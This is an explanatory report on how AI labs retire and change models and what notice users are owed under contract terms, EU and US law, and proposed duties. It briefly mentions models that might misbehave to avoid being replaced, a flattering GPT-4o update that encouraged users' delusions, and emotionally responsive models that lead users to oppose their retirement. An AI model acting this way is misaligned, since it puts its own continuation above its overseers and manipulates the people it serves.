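These dates are tentative, however, and don't rule out an interruption. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. The suspension lasted 19 days, and the app's notes announced it only on the day it began.

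Anthropic reported in a note of 16 January 2026 that it had already removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from the menu in its app. It had not warned of this in any entry from the previous three months, though it may have told users in the app itself. Developers could still use Opus 4 through the API for another five months and Opus 4.1 for more than six.

The uncertainty can lead users to campaign before they know whether a model will be retired. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* describes how people who regarded Sonnet 4.5 as a companion campaigned to save it. IBTimes UK found nothing in their discussion confirming that Anthropic had announced a shutdown.

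After a lab retires a model from its own API, developers may still find it on another company's platform. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its API, and kept one Cohere model for about 11 months longer than Cohere did. Because schedules differ, Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to look up the retirement date that applies to them rather than rely on an email.

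Business customers sometimes get more useful warnings. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces a notice about replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants. The notice warned that responses might differ in tone, formatting or quality. Customers also had a period to test the new model and could postpone the switch once, for 30 days. A warning, a test period and the option to postpone would also help a novelist.

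### What Anthropic keeps after a model retires

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company has publicly released, and of future models it uses extensively within the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Anthropic acknowledged that some people value a particular model's character even when newer models are more capable, and that researchers need old models for comparison. It also wanted to reduce the risk that models would misbehave to avoid being replaced, and to allow for the more speculative possibility that retirement affects a model's welfare.

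Anthropic interviews each model before retiring it and stores the transcript, though it doesn't promise to act on any preferences the model expresses. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers included a request for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a help page for those users.

Keeping the weights means that Anthropic could bring a model back, but it doesn't give users access in the meantime. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves, and it doesn't promise to restore any retired model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitments for going further than anything at other labs, but thought much remained to be done on practical access to old models.

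Anthropic has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to users. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model in the Claude app after its retirement on 5 January 2026, and developers can ask for it through the API. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were especially fond of it, and did not commit to doing the same for every later model. Between February and August 2026, it retired six more models from the API, and requests to them now fail.

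If Anthropic did bring back another model years later, the assistant might behave differently even with the same weights, because the promise doesn't cover the filters, memory features or other software that surrounded the model. Anthropic's public archive of system prompts would help to recreate only part of the old experience. Researchers who call the model through the API could avoid some of these differences, so a restored model might be more useful to them than to someone hoping to resume an old conversation.

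For people who can't keep their model, Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends trying familiar prompts on newer models as soon as Anthropic announces a retirement. That works only if the announcement comes before the model disappears, and the app's notes didn't ensure this for Opus 4 and 4.1. The page also suggests turning on memory and asking Claude to write instructions for itself based on conversations the user enjoyed. Babu and colleagues' experiments suggest that users should check that those instructions state explicit rules.

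Anthropic admits that these methods can't fully reproduce a particular model. It also reminds people that it has deprecated most models about a year after release. At that rate, a novelist who starts a seven-month book with an eight-month-old model should plan to finish it with a different one.

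## What the law requires when a service changes

A subscriber whose assistant has changed may have rights under the contract with the provider and under consumer law. AI companies reserve broad freedom to change their services, but they make firmer promises to users in Europe, where the law limits that freedom.

### What providers promise in their terms

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to individual users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI promises these users at least 30 days' notice of changes to its terms or services that "materially adversely impact" them, but it does not promise to keep the services "in their current form" for any period.

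For most other users, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) contain a narrower promise. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice only for harmful changes to the terms themselves, so it can replace a model without notice if the terms stay the same. It also promises advance notice and a refund of unused payments if it discontinues its services. But the terms define those services as products such as ChatGPT, which remained available after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, so removing one model may not count as discontinuing a service.

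Anthropic and Google also have special terms for Europe. The table covers consumer accounts.

| Terms | Changes that require notice | Notice promised | If the user leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Europe | Changes to terms or services that materially harm the user | At least 30 days | Usually no refund for the current billing period |
| OpenAI, general | Harmful changes to the terms; an end to the services | At least 30 days for terms; no set period for an end to the services | Refund only if OpenAI ends the services or the law requires it |
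| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | Changes that materially reduce features, availability or functionality | At least 30 days "where feasible" | Refund for the rest of a subscription bought on its website |
| Anthropic, general | None, though it will try to warn users if it stops offering a service | None | No refund unless the law requires it |
| Google, EEA and Switzerland | Changes that harm access or use | "Reasonable advance notice" by email | Right to end the contract if the harm is more than minor |

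Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to modify its services "at any time without notice to you" and without liability. Its European terms promise notice where feasible, so a novelist in Dublin has a protection that one in Boston lacks. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) come closest to the wording of EU law. Google promises to change or stop services only for "valid reasons", which include a fall in user numbers. An older general version of these terms also promised reasonable notice of material changes that hurt users.

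OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with 15 days' notice. If the European clause was in force then, any European subscriber whom the removal materially harmed should have had 30 days' notice. The clause concerns the effect on the individual user, so OpenAI's argument that few people still used the model would not settle the matter. OpenAI could reply that the removal caused no material harm because its newer models did the same work.

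A notice clause in a contract is more dependable than a notice period on a help page. Facchini found that providers publish their notice periods in documentation they can edit at any time. In both cases the study could check, the provider gave less notice than promised. OpenAI would find it harder to drop the 30-day notice period from its consumer terms, because it has promised 30 days' notice of any harmful change to those terms.

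Professional writers may have weaker rights than hobbyists. Anthropic's European terms forbid commercial use, so a novelist with a publisher's contract may be breaking them. OpenAI allows commercial use in Europe but adds a section that limits its liability and sends disputes to San Francisco courts. Companies that buy through OpenAI's *Services Agreement* receive an email if an update materially reduces functionality, but a change that only makes the model's prose duller might not count as a material reduction.

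### Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), the European Union's Digital Content Directive, covers contracts in which a business supplies digital content or an online service to a consumer. It can also protect people who provide personal data instead of paying. EU countries have had to apply its rules since 1 January 2022. The directive fully harmonises the rules on modifying a service, so a subscriber should have the same rights in France as in Finland.

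Article 19 applies when a provider supplies a service over time and changes it beyond what is necessary to keep it in conformity. Conformity means that the service matches the contract and has the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. The provider may make such a change only if it meets these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra for it.
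- The provider tells the consumer about it clearly and comprehensibly.
- If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the provider also gives reasonable advance notice on a durable medium, meaning one that the consumer can store, such as an email. The notice must explain what will change and when, and tell the consumer about the right to end the contract or the option to keep the old version.

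If the change harms a consumer in more than a minor way, they can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The deadline would have been 15 March 2026 for a model whose removal was announced on 29 January and took effect on 13 February.

This right to end the contract does not apply if the provider lets the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still conforms. The provider does not have to offer this option, so Article 19 allows a dissatisfied subscriber to end the contract but does not entitle them to the old model.

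### When a novelist's assistant changes manner

Suppose a hobby novelist in Lyon has paid for a chat assistant for seven months. The provider retrains the model, which now writes shorter, more cheerful scenes and criticises weak ones less bluntly. The provider mentions "improvements" on a web page but doesn't email subscribers.

It's unclear whether Article 19 covers this change. The directive predates ChatGPT by more than three years and doesn't define "modification". *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a law journal article, treats the word's meaning as one of its main questions. New weights seem to fit the ordinary meaning, and so does a new system prompt that changes every answer. It is less clear whether the provider would have to report hundreds of small adjustments.

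The provider might also argue that the change was necessary to keep the service in conformity. This argument would be strong for a security repair, and fairly strong for OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, since users can reasonably expect an assistant not to encourage their delusions. It would be weaker for a change made only to suit average tastes. Accidental faults, such as those that made Claude write Thai characters in English answers, are better understood as failures of conformity. The subscriber could ask the provider to repair the service, and might be entitled to a lower price if it didn't.

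If Article 19 applies, the contract must give a valid reason for the change. OpenAI's European terms list security, legal changes and new technology as reasons, but they also allow changes made "in the usual course of developing our Services", which could cover almost any update. A court might accept that reason because AI services develop constantly, or reject it because a reason that broad gives the consumer no protection.

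A provider can easily meet the cost condition if the subscription price stays the same. The condition matters more when a provider keeps the old model only for people who pay more. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, free users didn't get it. Free users would have to buy a subscription to keep the old model, so a provider in that position couldn't use the model's availability to deny them the right to leave. A pinned snapshot in the API would raise the same problem, since developers pay for each use.

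The duty to give consumers clear notice applies even to minor or welcome changes. On a plain reading, a silent update breaches it if the update goes beyond what is needed to keep the service in conformity with the contract, however little it affects the novel. Announcing "improvements" on a web page may not be clear enough if the notice leaves out what the assistant will do differently. But Article 19 gives the consumer no right to end the contract over a minor change, so enforcement would depend on national authorities and consumer organisations.

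The novelist would probably find it hardest to show that the harm is more than minor. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the directive calls for an objective assessment, based on the purpose of the service and what is normal for services of that type. A judge might see the assistant as a general tool that still drafts, edits and answers questions, and treat its humour as a matter of taste. The novelist would have a stronger case if the provider had advertised the assistant for long creative projects, or if saved prompts showed that it now refused scenes it used to write. The argument would then be about whether the assistant can still do the job, rather than whether its prose is worse.

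If the harm is more than minor, the web page is not enough. The novelist should have received a storable message describing the change and giving its date. OpenAI's European terms allow notice by email or inside the product, but a pop-up that disappears would hardly qualify as a durable medium. Google and Anthropic promise notice except in urgent situations. Article 19 has no such exception, so a provider that changes a model overnight for safety would probably have to argue that the change preserved conformity.

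Article 19 doesn't specify how long a company must keep the unmodified service available. OpenAI let paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after releasing its successor. If three months is enough, the novelist has no right to leave when the new model arrives, but could argue that the old model's later removal is a second modification with its own notice and 30-day period.

Even if every argument succeeds, the remedy may disappoint the novelist. The provider would refund the unused part of the subscription, which for a monthly plan is a few euros, and would generally have to let the novelist retrieve uploaded chapters and old conversations. Anthropic's European terms also let users ask, with two months' written notice, to move their exportable data to another service. ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* explains that the directive leaves compensation for harm to national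 law. A claim for losing the skill built over seven months with the old model would therefore depend on where the novelist lives, and that loss is hard to value in money.

A professional novelist may not count as a consumer, because the directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession. If someone uses the assistant partly for a book under contract and partly for private letters, member states can decide whether the protection applies.

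### What the AI Act requires after a modification

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, but it was not designed to make them tell users about changes in tone. Article 53 requires these providers to write technical documentation for each model, keep it up to date, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.

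For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A retrained model could therefore require new safety work if it became much better at helping with cyberattacks, but not if it only became less funny.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to update their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years. This history would be useful mainly to regulators, because the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation.

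| Information | Main recipient | What an app user can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No right to see it |
| Information about capabilities and limits | Companies that build on the model | Only what those companies pass on |
| Safety reports on the most capable models | AI Office | Sometimes a published summary |
| Summary of training content | The public | A description of data sources, not of behaviour |

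The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require the app to identify the version.

Abraham and Bucknall point out that European rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change or test the model again. The Commission's guidelines include one numerical threshold, a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which helps determine when another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model to sound warmer would normally use far less, and editing a system prompt uses no training computation at all.

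When the original provider retrains a model, the guidelines treat the new version as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider's duties continue, but an update that changes the model's personality need not count as releasing a new model.

Abraham and Bucknall also note that most current duties apply to the model itself, while users deal with a larger system that includes filters, routers and instructions. A complete and accurate file on each model could, for example, have left out OpenAI's safety router.

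The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, which include hiring software but not ordinary writing assistants. Facchini notes that their providers must assess whether the systems conform to the Act and monitor them once they are on sale. These duties apply to the system, so the maker of a hiring tool has to answer for the language model inside it, even if another company supplies that model and can change it.

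### State and federal law in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 19. The closest laws cover catastrophic risk, vulnerable users of companion chatbots, and misleading business practices.

| Law | Main duty | Does it cover a change of personality? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Possibly, but the report need not describe manner |
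| California's SB 243 | Disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial where people could be misled; have a procedure for suicidal users | No |
| New York's AI companion law | Remind users that the companion isn't human; have a procedure for suicidal users | No |
| Section 5 of the federal FTC Act | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Only if the change, or what the company told users about it, was unfair or deceptive |

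SB 53 covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

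SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". A developer could reasonably conclude that giving a model a warmer tone doesn't qualify, since tone has little to do with catastrophic risk. Even if the developer published a report, a novelist might learn from it that a new version existed and which languages it handled, but not how it wrote dialogue. SB 53 still comes closer to requiring public notice than most of the AI Act's rules do, because the developer must put the report on its website.

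California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, a definition that might cover a general assistant. New York's more specific definition refers to remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining personal dialogue. Neither law requires a company to preserve a companion's personality or to warn users before changing it.

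Both laws could cause such changes. A company that adds a suicide-prevention procedure may make its companion interrupt conversations it used to continue, including a scene in which a fictional character considers suicide. Regulators can also cause a change directly, as Italy's did with a 2023 order to Replika's maker. A general duty to give long notice would have to allow for such cases.

Section 5 of the FTC Act is the most flexible of the four. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company sold annual subscriptions by promising a year's access to one model while already planning to withdraw it in a month, it would be at serious risk of violating Section 5. A company that promised only "our best model" could replace that model without making the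 claim false.

To find a practice unfair, the Commission must show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Removing a model without notice helps show that users couldn't avoid the harm. But the Commission would also have to weigh the new model's benefits, and its long-standing policy is that emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair. A case based on someone's grief for a companion would therefore be harder to make than one based on a business's measurable losses. Consumers can't sue under Section 5 themselves, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

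### Suing over a removed model

The families who sued OpenAI over GPT-4o complained about what it said to users. Someone who sued over its removal would have to argue instead that OpenAI owed subscribers continued access to the same model. Lawsuits like the families' give OpenAI a reason to withdraw the model quickly.

OpenAI's general terms make it harder to win a claim over a model's removal. The company provides its services "as is" and caps its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Where that cap is valid, a subscriber who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240. The terms also exclude lost profits, so a user couldn't recover profits lost because a book was delayed.

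Most users must also bring their claims separately, to a private arbitrator, unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account or use a small claims court. Before arbitration, both sides must spend up to 60 days trying to settle. The terms ban class actions, which would otherwise let thousands of people with small losses share the cost of one case. If 25 or more people bring similar claims through the same lawyers within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50.

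A claimant might rely on Sam Altman's August 2025 post, which promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement of GPT-4o. But OpenAI's terms of 1 January 2026 state that they are the entire agreement about the services and replace earlier agreements, so OpenAI could argue that they cancelled any commitment in the post. The claimant would also have to persuade an arbitrator that "plenty" meant more than 15 days.

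European subscribers have an easier route to court. OpenAI's European terms let consumers sue in their local courts and don't require arbitration, and EU law allows approved consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many people over breaches of the Digital Content Directive. An organisation could ask a court to order a provider to notify users properly, which may help them more than individual refunds of a few euros. Such a case could also settle whether a change in a model's manner counts as a modification and when its effect is more than minor.

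The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could eventually change these rules. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, after a consultation that focused on manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalisation and subscription problems. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on the law, which usually takes more than a year. A novelist in Lyon whose assistant changes in December 2026 therefore has to rely on Article 19.

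## How much notice and choice labs should give

A lab can legally replace a novelist's AI assistant in the middle of a book. Whether it owes the novelist more than the law requires depends on the duty. For example, an emergency may excuse a lab from warning users before a change, but not from telling them afterwards.

### Five possible duties and their grounds

| Duty | What the novelist would get | Main ground |
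|---|---|---|
| Say that a change happened | A dated note that the model, its instructions or a filter has changed | Users can't see the change themselves |
| Warn beforehand | Time to save test prompts and finish a chapter | The provider encouraged users to rely on the assistant |
| Explain the change | A description of how answers will differ, and why | Users can't see the change, and need to decide whether to stay |
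| Keep the old version for a time | A few months with both versions | Payment and encouraged reliance |
| Help affected users | Export tools, advice on switching and, for someone in distress, a route to human support | Vulnerability |

A lab's first duty, and the easiest to justify, is to tell users how a model has changed. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes that users typically have no record of what changed in a model and no way to decline the change. The lab knows what it changed and can describe it in a sentence. It owes this notice to free users as much as to subscribers.

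The case for warnings and explanations rests more on reliance. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers of assistants people use for months are fiduciaries, who, like trustees, must use their power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. Developers control an assistant's behaviour and memory, and users can't protect themselves against those choices but come to rely on the assistant over time. These facts alone are not enough, since employers have power over their employees without being fiduciaries. Lange adds that by designing an assistant that seems attentive and constant, the developer has in effect promised to act for the user. The argument applies to companions and also to a general assistant that someone has used for months with custom instructions.

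Lange concludes that developers may make material changes but owe users advance notice, reasons, a reasonable transition period and, where possible, a history they can take with them. The weakest step in the argument is the implied promise, because OpenAI expressly declines in its terms to commit to keeping its services in their current form. Lange replies that fiduciary law can hold people to such promises even when a contract disclaims them. A reader who doubts this can still accept a more modest argument, that a company selling memory and project folders invites people to start long projects and should give them a chance to prepare when it changes the assistant.

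Payment is a reason to offer a period when both the old and new models are available, particularly to users who have paid in advance, but a subscription to whatever model is current doesn't entitle anyone to a particular one. Vulnerability doesn't depend on payment, and a free user in crisis has a stronger claim to help than a subscriber who misses the old model's sense of humor.

An explanation should also address each kind of change separately. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of companions withdrawn in China, recommends covering account access, memory, model behaviour, export and deletion individually rather than in one general notice. A novelist who learns that the model will change but the chapter files will stay can prepare for different model behaviour rather than lost files.

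In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) found 27,560 #keep4o posts that contained a specific demand. In 46% of them, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 12% included a request for fair notice, migration periods or adequate replacements, 3.5% for long-term preservation and 1% for compensation or similar redress. A post could contain several demands. Wu labelled the posts with GPT-4o mini and has not yet checked the reliability of these categories. Like Lai's sample, the posts aren't evidence of how other users would rank the duties.

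A separate argument is that retirement may wrong the models themselves, if they have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of its reasons for preserving old models.

### Five objections

| Objection | Reply | What it defeats | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent safety fixes can't wait | The lab can tell users as it makes the fix | Advance warning, and access to the unsafe version | Saying, explaining and helping |
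| Some old behaviour is harmful | Silence doesn't make the correction safer | Keeping the harmful behaviour available | The other four duties |
| Details may help attackers | Most users need only a general description | Publishing exact rules and thresholds | A general explanation and the other four duties |
| Old models cost computing power | The overlap can be short, or users can pay for it | Keeping every version indefinitely | A limited overlap and the other four duties |
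| Constant notices would go unread | Labs can log small changes and send notices about large ones | Telling every user about every change | A public log, notices of large changes, and the duties to keep old versions and help |

Even after accounting for all five objections, labs still have some duty to say that a model has changed. Their duty to keep the old version is the easiest to argue against.

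Some changes are too urgent for advance notice. OpenAI could hardly have given 30 days' notice before withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. But changes of tone are rarely that urgent. Lange accepts that developers may have to revise a model to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect children, as long as safety is the real reason and not a cover for a commercial one. Outsiders can't easily check a company's motives, so Lange recommends that developers keep a written rationale for later review.

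It is harder to decide who should judge whether a model's old behaviour was harmful. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to emotions can lead users to oppose its retirement. If so, users' protests are poor evidence that the model was good for them. But a lab could use the same reasoning to dismiss any complaint, including a novelist's that the new model edits less well.

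Lange considers a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users. The developer announces the change, gives its reasons and expects to lose business. Lange still thinks it has exceeded its authority, because users never asked it to decide how they should use the assistant. Such a change would need a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. This argument is persuasive for changes to bluntness or chattiness, but less so for changes to a model that encourages delusions, since the user's wish to keep that model may be part of the problem.

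Even a justified removal can leave people needing help. After a 14-year-old's suicide, Character.AI banned users under 18 from open-ended chat with its companions. *"Death" of a Chatbot* calls the ban much needed but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". Removal may not end the relationship, because participants in *Large Language Lovers* intended to get around restrictions on their companions.

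The objection about attackers applies only to how much a lab explains. A crime novelist needs to know that a filter has become stricter about poisonings. The lab can announce that without publishing the filter's threshold or the phrases it misses, which someone trying to defeat the filter would want.

### When a change deserves a notice

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, take the problem of unread notices seriously. Telling users about every update would overload them, and telling them nothing would leave them relying on habits that no longer fit the system. They propose that a provider measure the system at launch and after each update, and tell users when the difference passes a threshold:

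Δ(*m*₀, *m*ᵢ) > ε

Here *m*₀ stands for the measurements at launch, *m*ᵢ for those after update *i*, Δ for the distance between them and ε for the threshold. Because the rule always compares with the launch version, it can detect small changes that add up. Suppose an assistant refuses 6% of borderline requests at launch, then 8%, 10% and 12% after three updates, and the threshold is 5 percentage points. Each update raises the rate by only 2 points, but the third puts it 6 points above the launch rate and triggers a notice.

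A novelist who began a book after the second update has seen a rise of only 2 points. The provider could instead measure from the start of each project, since the app already has that date.

Ferrario and Hatherley show what a notice could look like, using an invented hospital system that helps doctors decide where to send stroke patients. After an update, the system recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients, although its overall accuracy has improved slightly. A short banner gives the date and names the affected group, a linked summary describes the differences, and auditors get a full log. A writing app could similarly show a line in the project saying that the model changed on 5 May and may criticise drafts more gently. Researchers still need to test whether such notices help people adjust.

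### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Even with a rule for notices, someone has to decide which changes it covers. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | A full re-evaluation under the AI Act, and possibly a new legal classification |
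| Drift | A shift beyond a set threshold in answers to a large collection of prompts | Updated documentation under the EU's code of practice |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or the computation allowed per answer | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

The numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and how to set them remains open. A drift test could convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings from before and after an update. It could also count how often answers follow a required format.

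The triggers mainly determine when a lab must say that a model has changed and explain the change. None requires a lab to warn users beforehand, keep the old version or help anyone. Three hypothetical changes show how the triggers would work in practice.

| Change | Capability trigger | Drift trigger | Component trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter starts to block detailed poisonings in fiction | Only if the safety questions include such scenes | Only if enough of the prompts do | Yes |
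| Retraining makes the assistant's tone warmer | Probably not | Probably, if the prompts include ordinary conversation | No |
| The provider stores the weights at 4 bits instead of 16 | Only if scores or refusals shift enough | Only if answers shift enough | Not as listed |

When a provider adds a new refusal rule, it must log the change to the filter, so the crime novelist could trace the blocked chapter to it. Whether the change sets off the capability trigger depends on the test questions. If they are all plainly dangerous requests that the assistant already refused, the refusal rate won't change. If they include fiction and the rate rises from 6% to 15%, the provider may have to re-evaluate the whole model because it became more cautious. That could discourage useful safety fixes unless the provider can make the fix first and finish the evaluation later.

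If a provider makes a model's tone warmer by retraining it, only the drift trigger is likely to apply, because the weights are not on the list of components. The provider would then update documentation that regulators can request but that it need not publish, so the novelist might not hear about the change. If the provider produced the same warmth by editing the system prompt, it would have to log a disclosure. The change could feel identical to the user either way, so to protect users, the drift trigger would also have to lead to a public note.

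Abraham and Bucknall classify quantization as a change to the model but don't list it as a component, so a provider could switch to a cheaper 4-bit format without disclosure if the measured effects stayed below both thresholds. Adding numerical precision to the list of components would close this gap with little extra work. If the answers barely changed, a line in a public log would be enough.

### How providers could tune models to the tests

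Providers would be tempted to game any fixed test. This is an example of Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A provider could train a model to keep its old answers to the test prompts while its other answers changed. It could also press for a test collection with a lot of mathematics and little fiction, or split a large update into several small ones if each version were compared only with the previous one.

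Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly and giving qualified outsiders a secret set. If an update changed 2% of answers to the public prompts but 12% of answers to comparable secret prompts, the gap would suggest that the provider had protected its public score. Abraham and Bucknall expect these measures to reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because a provider may learn the secret prompts once testers send them through its API.

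Outside testing also needs legal protection, because most of the developers they studied have terms that may discourage it. They propose a safe harbour for public-interest testing. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

Providers are likely to resist the triggers, which would raise their costs, expose them to audits and limit their freedom to make quiet changes. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Ferrario and Hatherley describe one such approach, in which makers of medical AI software tell the US regulator which changes they expect to make and how they will control them. A chat provider could similarly announce that it may adjust tone during the next three months but will not tighten its rules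 on fiction except in an emergency. These precedents show that fast-moving industries can follow such rules, but not that the benefits would justify the burden for a writing assistant, where most mistakes do less damage than a faulty medical device.

The Scorecard is good evidence that outsiders lack the information they need, but it doesn't show that the triggers would supply that information, because nobody has tried them yet.

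### Releasing updates to less invested users first

Julian De Freitas, who led the Replika studies, suggests in the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* that companion apps release updates first to less invested users, such as those on free plans. He says this would let companies see whether an update is well received before it reaches heavy users.

Updating people with little attachment to the old version first would catch faults that affect everyone, and would give heavy users some warning if the company announced this first stage. But it would reveal little about how losing the old version would affect people who depend on it. Suppose an update ruins the work of one in five heavy users and bothers nobody else. If heavy users make up 2% of the first group, the update harms only 0.4% of that group, which the company could easily miss. The company would also have to ask some heavy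 users to volunteer to try the update, and let them return to the old version.

A free plan is only a rough sign that a user is less invested, since some free users talk to an AI companion every night. OpenAI has often done the opposite of what De Freitas suggests. In October 2026, for example, it gave GPT-6 to paying users a day before free users. His research supports the idea that updates can hurt attached users, but did not test staged release.

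### A paid tier for old models

The #Keep4o Community proposes that OpenAI charge an extra fee for access to an unchanged GPT-4o, with a visible daily allowance of perhaps 50,000 tokens on a basic plan and 200,000 on a premium one. It also wants OpenAI to keep the model in the API. The campaign argues that a frozen model needs no further training, that the allowance would control computing costs and that the fee would bring in revenue.

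The smaller allowance is about 125 pages a day, but it could run out quickly if the counter includes the earlier conversation sent to the model with each message. A single request in a 100-page chat would then use about 40,000 tokens.

The finances depend on how many people subscribe. If *F* is the yearly cost of keeping a minimum number of chips ready for the model, *n* is the number of subscribers and *v* is the computing cost of one subscriber's use, the break-even fee is:

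fee = *F*/*n* + *v*

If *F* were $2 million, 10,000 subscribers would each have to pay about $17 a month, before the cost of computing for their own messages. With 100,000 subscribers, each would pay less than $2 a month toward *F*. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. A commenter on thezvi's post asked how Anthropic's argument that every extra model adds to its costs fits with OpenAI offering around a hundred models in its API. The question is fair, but developers pay to use those models, so the comparison supports a paid tier more than free access.

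Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Opus 3 available to all paying subscribers is the closest real example. It shows that a lab can keep a retired model in its app, but not that a separate tier would pay for itself. Anthropic also chose a model it considered unusually well aligned, while GPT-4o is a harder case because of the lawsuits over its effects on vulnerable users. A promise of "no modifications" would prevent OpenAI from correcting a newly discovered danger, so a more realistic tier would freeze the weights but allow announced changes to the filters.

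Evidence of demand is also incomplete. The campaign's survey and Wu's counts show that some people badly want the model, but not how many would pay a given price. A trial with a published fee would measure that better than another survey. With a paid tier, users would also keep their right under Article 19 to end the contract, because the old version would cost extra.

A tier can't help if the provider goes out of business. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests insurance that would pay to keep a companion service running, or contracts that require the company to release its code. The code would not be enough to restore a companion without the model's weights. If the company also released the weights, nobody could later withdraw a version that proved harmful.

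### Designed endings

A designed ending is meant to prepare people to let go. *"Death" of a Chatbot* includes an untested sample design that shows the companion as a small cloud with a fixed life cycle. The main evidence for this approach is that Reddit users who had ended the relationship themselves found more closure. But those users may have already felt ready to leave, and an ending scheduled by the company is not the user's choice.

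The proposal is also in tension with the legacy tier, because De Freitas and colleagues found that being able to return to the old version reduced expected mourning for a companion that had turned cold. A company might reasonably offer that option after an unpopular update, and a clear ending when it is certain that the old version will not return. For a novelist, a firm retirement date would serve much the same purpose as the cloud's life cycle, without the farewell.

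### Testing by businesses that build on a model

Businesses that build products on a model can do some of the checking themselves. Chishti and colleagues propose that each business write down what its product needs from the model, group its tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and hold back any update that fails them. Their example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, always produce correctly formatted data and cause no security violations. In their small trial of Claude models, database and login code stayed fairly stable, while tasks with strict output formats changed more.

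A company that sells a novel-writing app could test plot memory, style and violent scenes in the same way. It would need far more than the trial's three to five runs per prompt. A model that breaks the format 45% of the time will still pass five runs in a row about once in 20 tries. To have the same chance of passing 60 runs in a row, a model would have to break the format only about 5% of the time.

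The trial supports the idea that targeted tests can find problems that an overall score would miss. It did not test whether businesses could afford to run them continuously. The tests can keep a harmful update from reaching customers only if the business can stay on the old version while it tests the new one. When a provider changes a model behind the same name without warning, the tests can reveal the damage only after customers have the new version. Businesses therefore need providers to give advance notice and keep both versions available for a time so that they can protect the novelists who use their apps.
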